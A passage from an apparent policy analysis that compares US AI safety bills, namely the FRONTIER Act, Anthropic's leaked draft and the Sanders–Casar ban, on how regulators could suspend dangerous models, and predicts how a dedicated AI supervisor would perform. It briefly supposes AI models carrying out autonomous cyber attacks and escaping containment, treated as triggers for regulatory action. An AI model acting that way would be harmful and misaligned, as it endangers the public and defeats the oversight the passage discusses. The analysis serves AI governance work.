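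One clause would let only the Commerce Secretary restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it covers any federal action with that "purpose or effect". If the OCC told thirty banks to stop using a model because it feared an autonomous cyber attack that would cause more than $1 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the order limited the model's release and was therefore unenforceable, even though it was addressed to the banks. The order would be easier to defend if the OCC based it on weaknesses in the banks' own controls.

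The bill also fails to connect the new office to sector supervisors. Large developers would summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal models for the Under Secretary, normally every three months. Had the bill been law, the Commerce Department might have learned about Mythos's hacking abilities before Anthropic's announcement. State attorneys general could sign up to receive these summaries, but the bill gives bank regulators no such right. The Federal Reserve would still have depended on someone deciding to tell it.

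### Anthropic's draft and the other proposals

Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would also put the Commerce Department in charge, but would give it much less power. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim nevertheless considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

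Requiring court approval protects a company from an official who misuses the power, a reasonable fear for a company the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk. It also makes the Silicon Valley Bank problem worse, because officials who already want more evidence would have to collect enough to win a lawsuit. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to critics that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

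Anthropic's draft bill bars every other agency from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A bank examiner could presumably still tell one bank to stop using a model, since it would remain available to everyone else. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

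| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Main safeguard | Licensed private verifiers | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A ban and a pause |
| How the government stops a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order | The Commerce Department asks a court | The law forbids the model from the start |
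| What sector supervisors would probably keep | Firms' use of AI, except restrictions based on imminent catastrophe | Firms' use of AI, but no power to suspend a model | Firms' use of whatever AI remains legal |

A ban would reduce the new department's need to judge each model's risk, but someone would still have to decide which models have the forbidden traits. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, banks might have to give up models they already use, and their supervisors would have to manage the change.

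None of the three would create a public body like the one Wills proposes, which would examine developers itself. The closest American proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would make government examination the main check on developers, with accredited private verifiers working under government supervision. Developers would also report quarterly on how far they had automated their own research.

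Senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The wider talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

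### Predictions on the six tests

A dedicated authority of the kind Wills describes has no track record, so everything here is a prediction, made on the assumption that a country passes a law close to his proposal and funds it properly.

The authority would probably have strong legal power over developers in its own country, including over their unreleased models, but little over a foreign company if banks can download its model and run it themselves. An American authority would gain most, while a British one would still have to bargain with companies that could keep their research abroad.

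Within a few years, the staff of a dedicated AI supervisor would probably understand models better than any banking supervisor does, if it paid enough to keep the best of them. METR's work suggests that a small, skilled team with good access to models can find real faults in them. But the AI supervisor's staff would know little about lending or medicine.

The authority's main advantage over existing supervisors would probably be better access to information. It should hear about a dangerous ability while the model is still in internal use, and it could keep requesting information without the developer's permission. Any benefit to banks or hospitals would depend on a duty to warn their supervisors, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

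An AI authority modeled on bank supervisors would probably have a good view of risks across developers but a poor view of how users depend on their models. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed supervisors for studying banks one at a time, and supervisors responded with stress tests and examinations of many banks together. An AI authority could similarly check every leading model for the same flaw. It would still need sector supervisors to identify which payments or hospital services would stop if it withdrew a model.

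The authority would have strong legal power to act but would probably hesitate to use it. Like the AI Office, it would have to weigh the disruption to the model's other users, and the developer would dispute estimates of the risk. Deadlines tied to events such as an escape would make the authority less likely to hesitate, but they could also force a suspension over a minor incident.

The authority would probably learn of a problem within days, but the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank gives little reason to expect it to act as quickly. Setting it up would also take time. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Even under this lighter American version, verifiers might therefore not examine the first developer until about eighteen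 months after the act became law.
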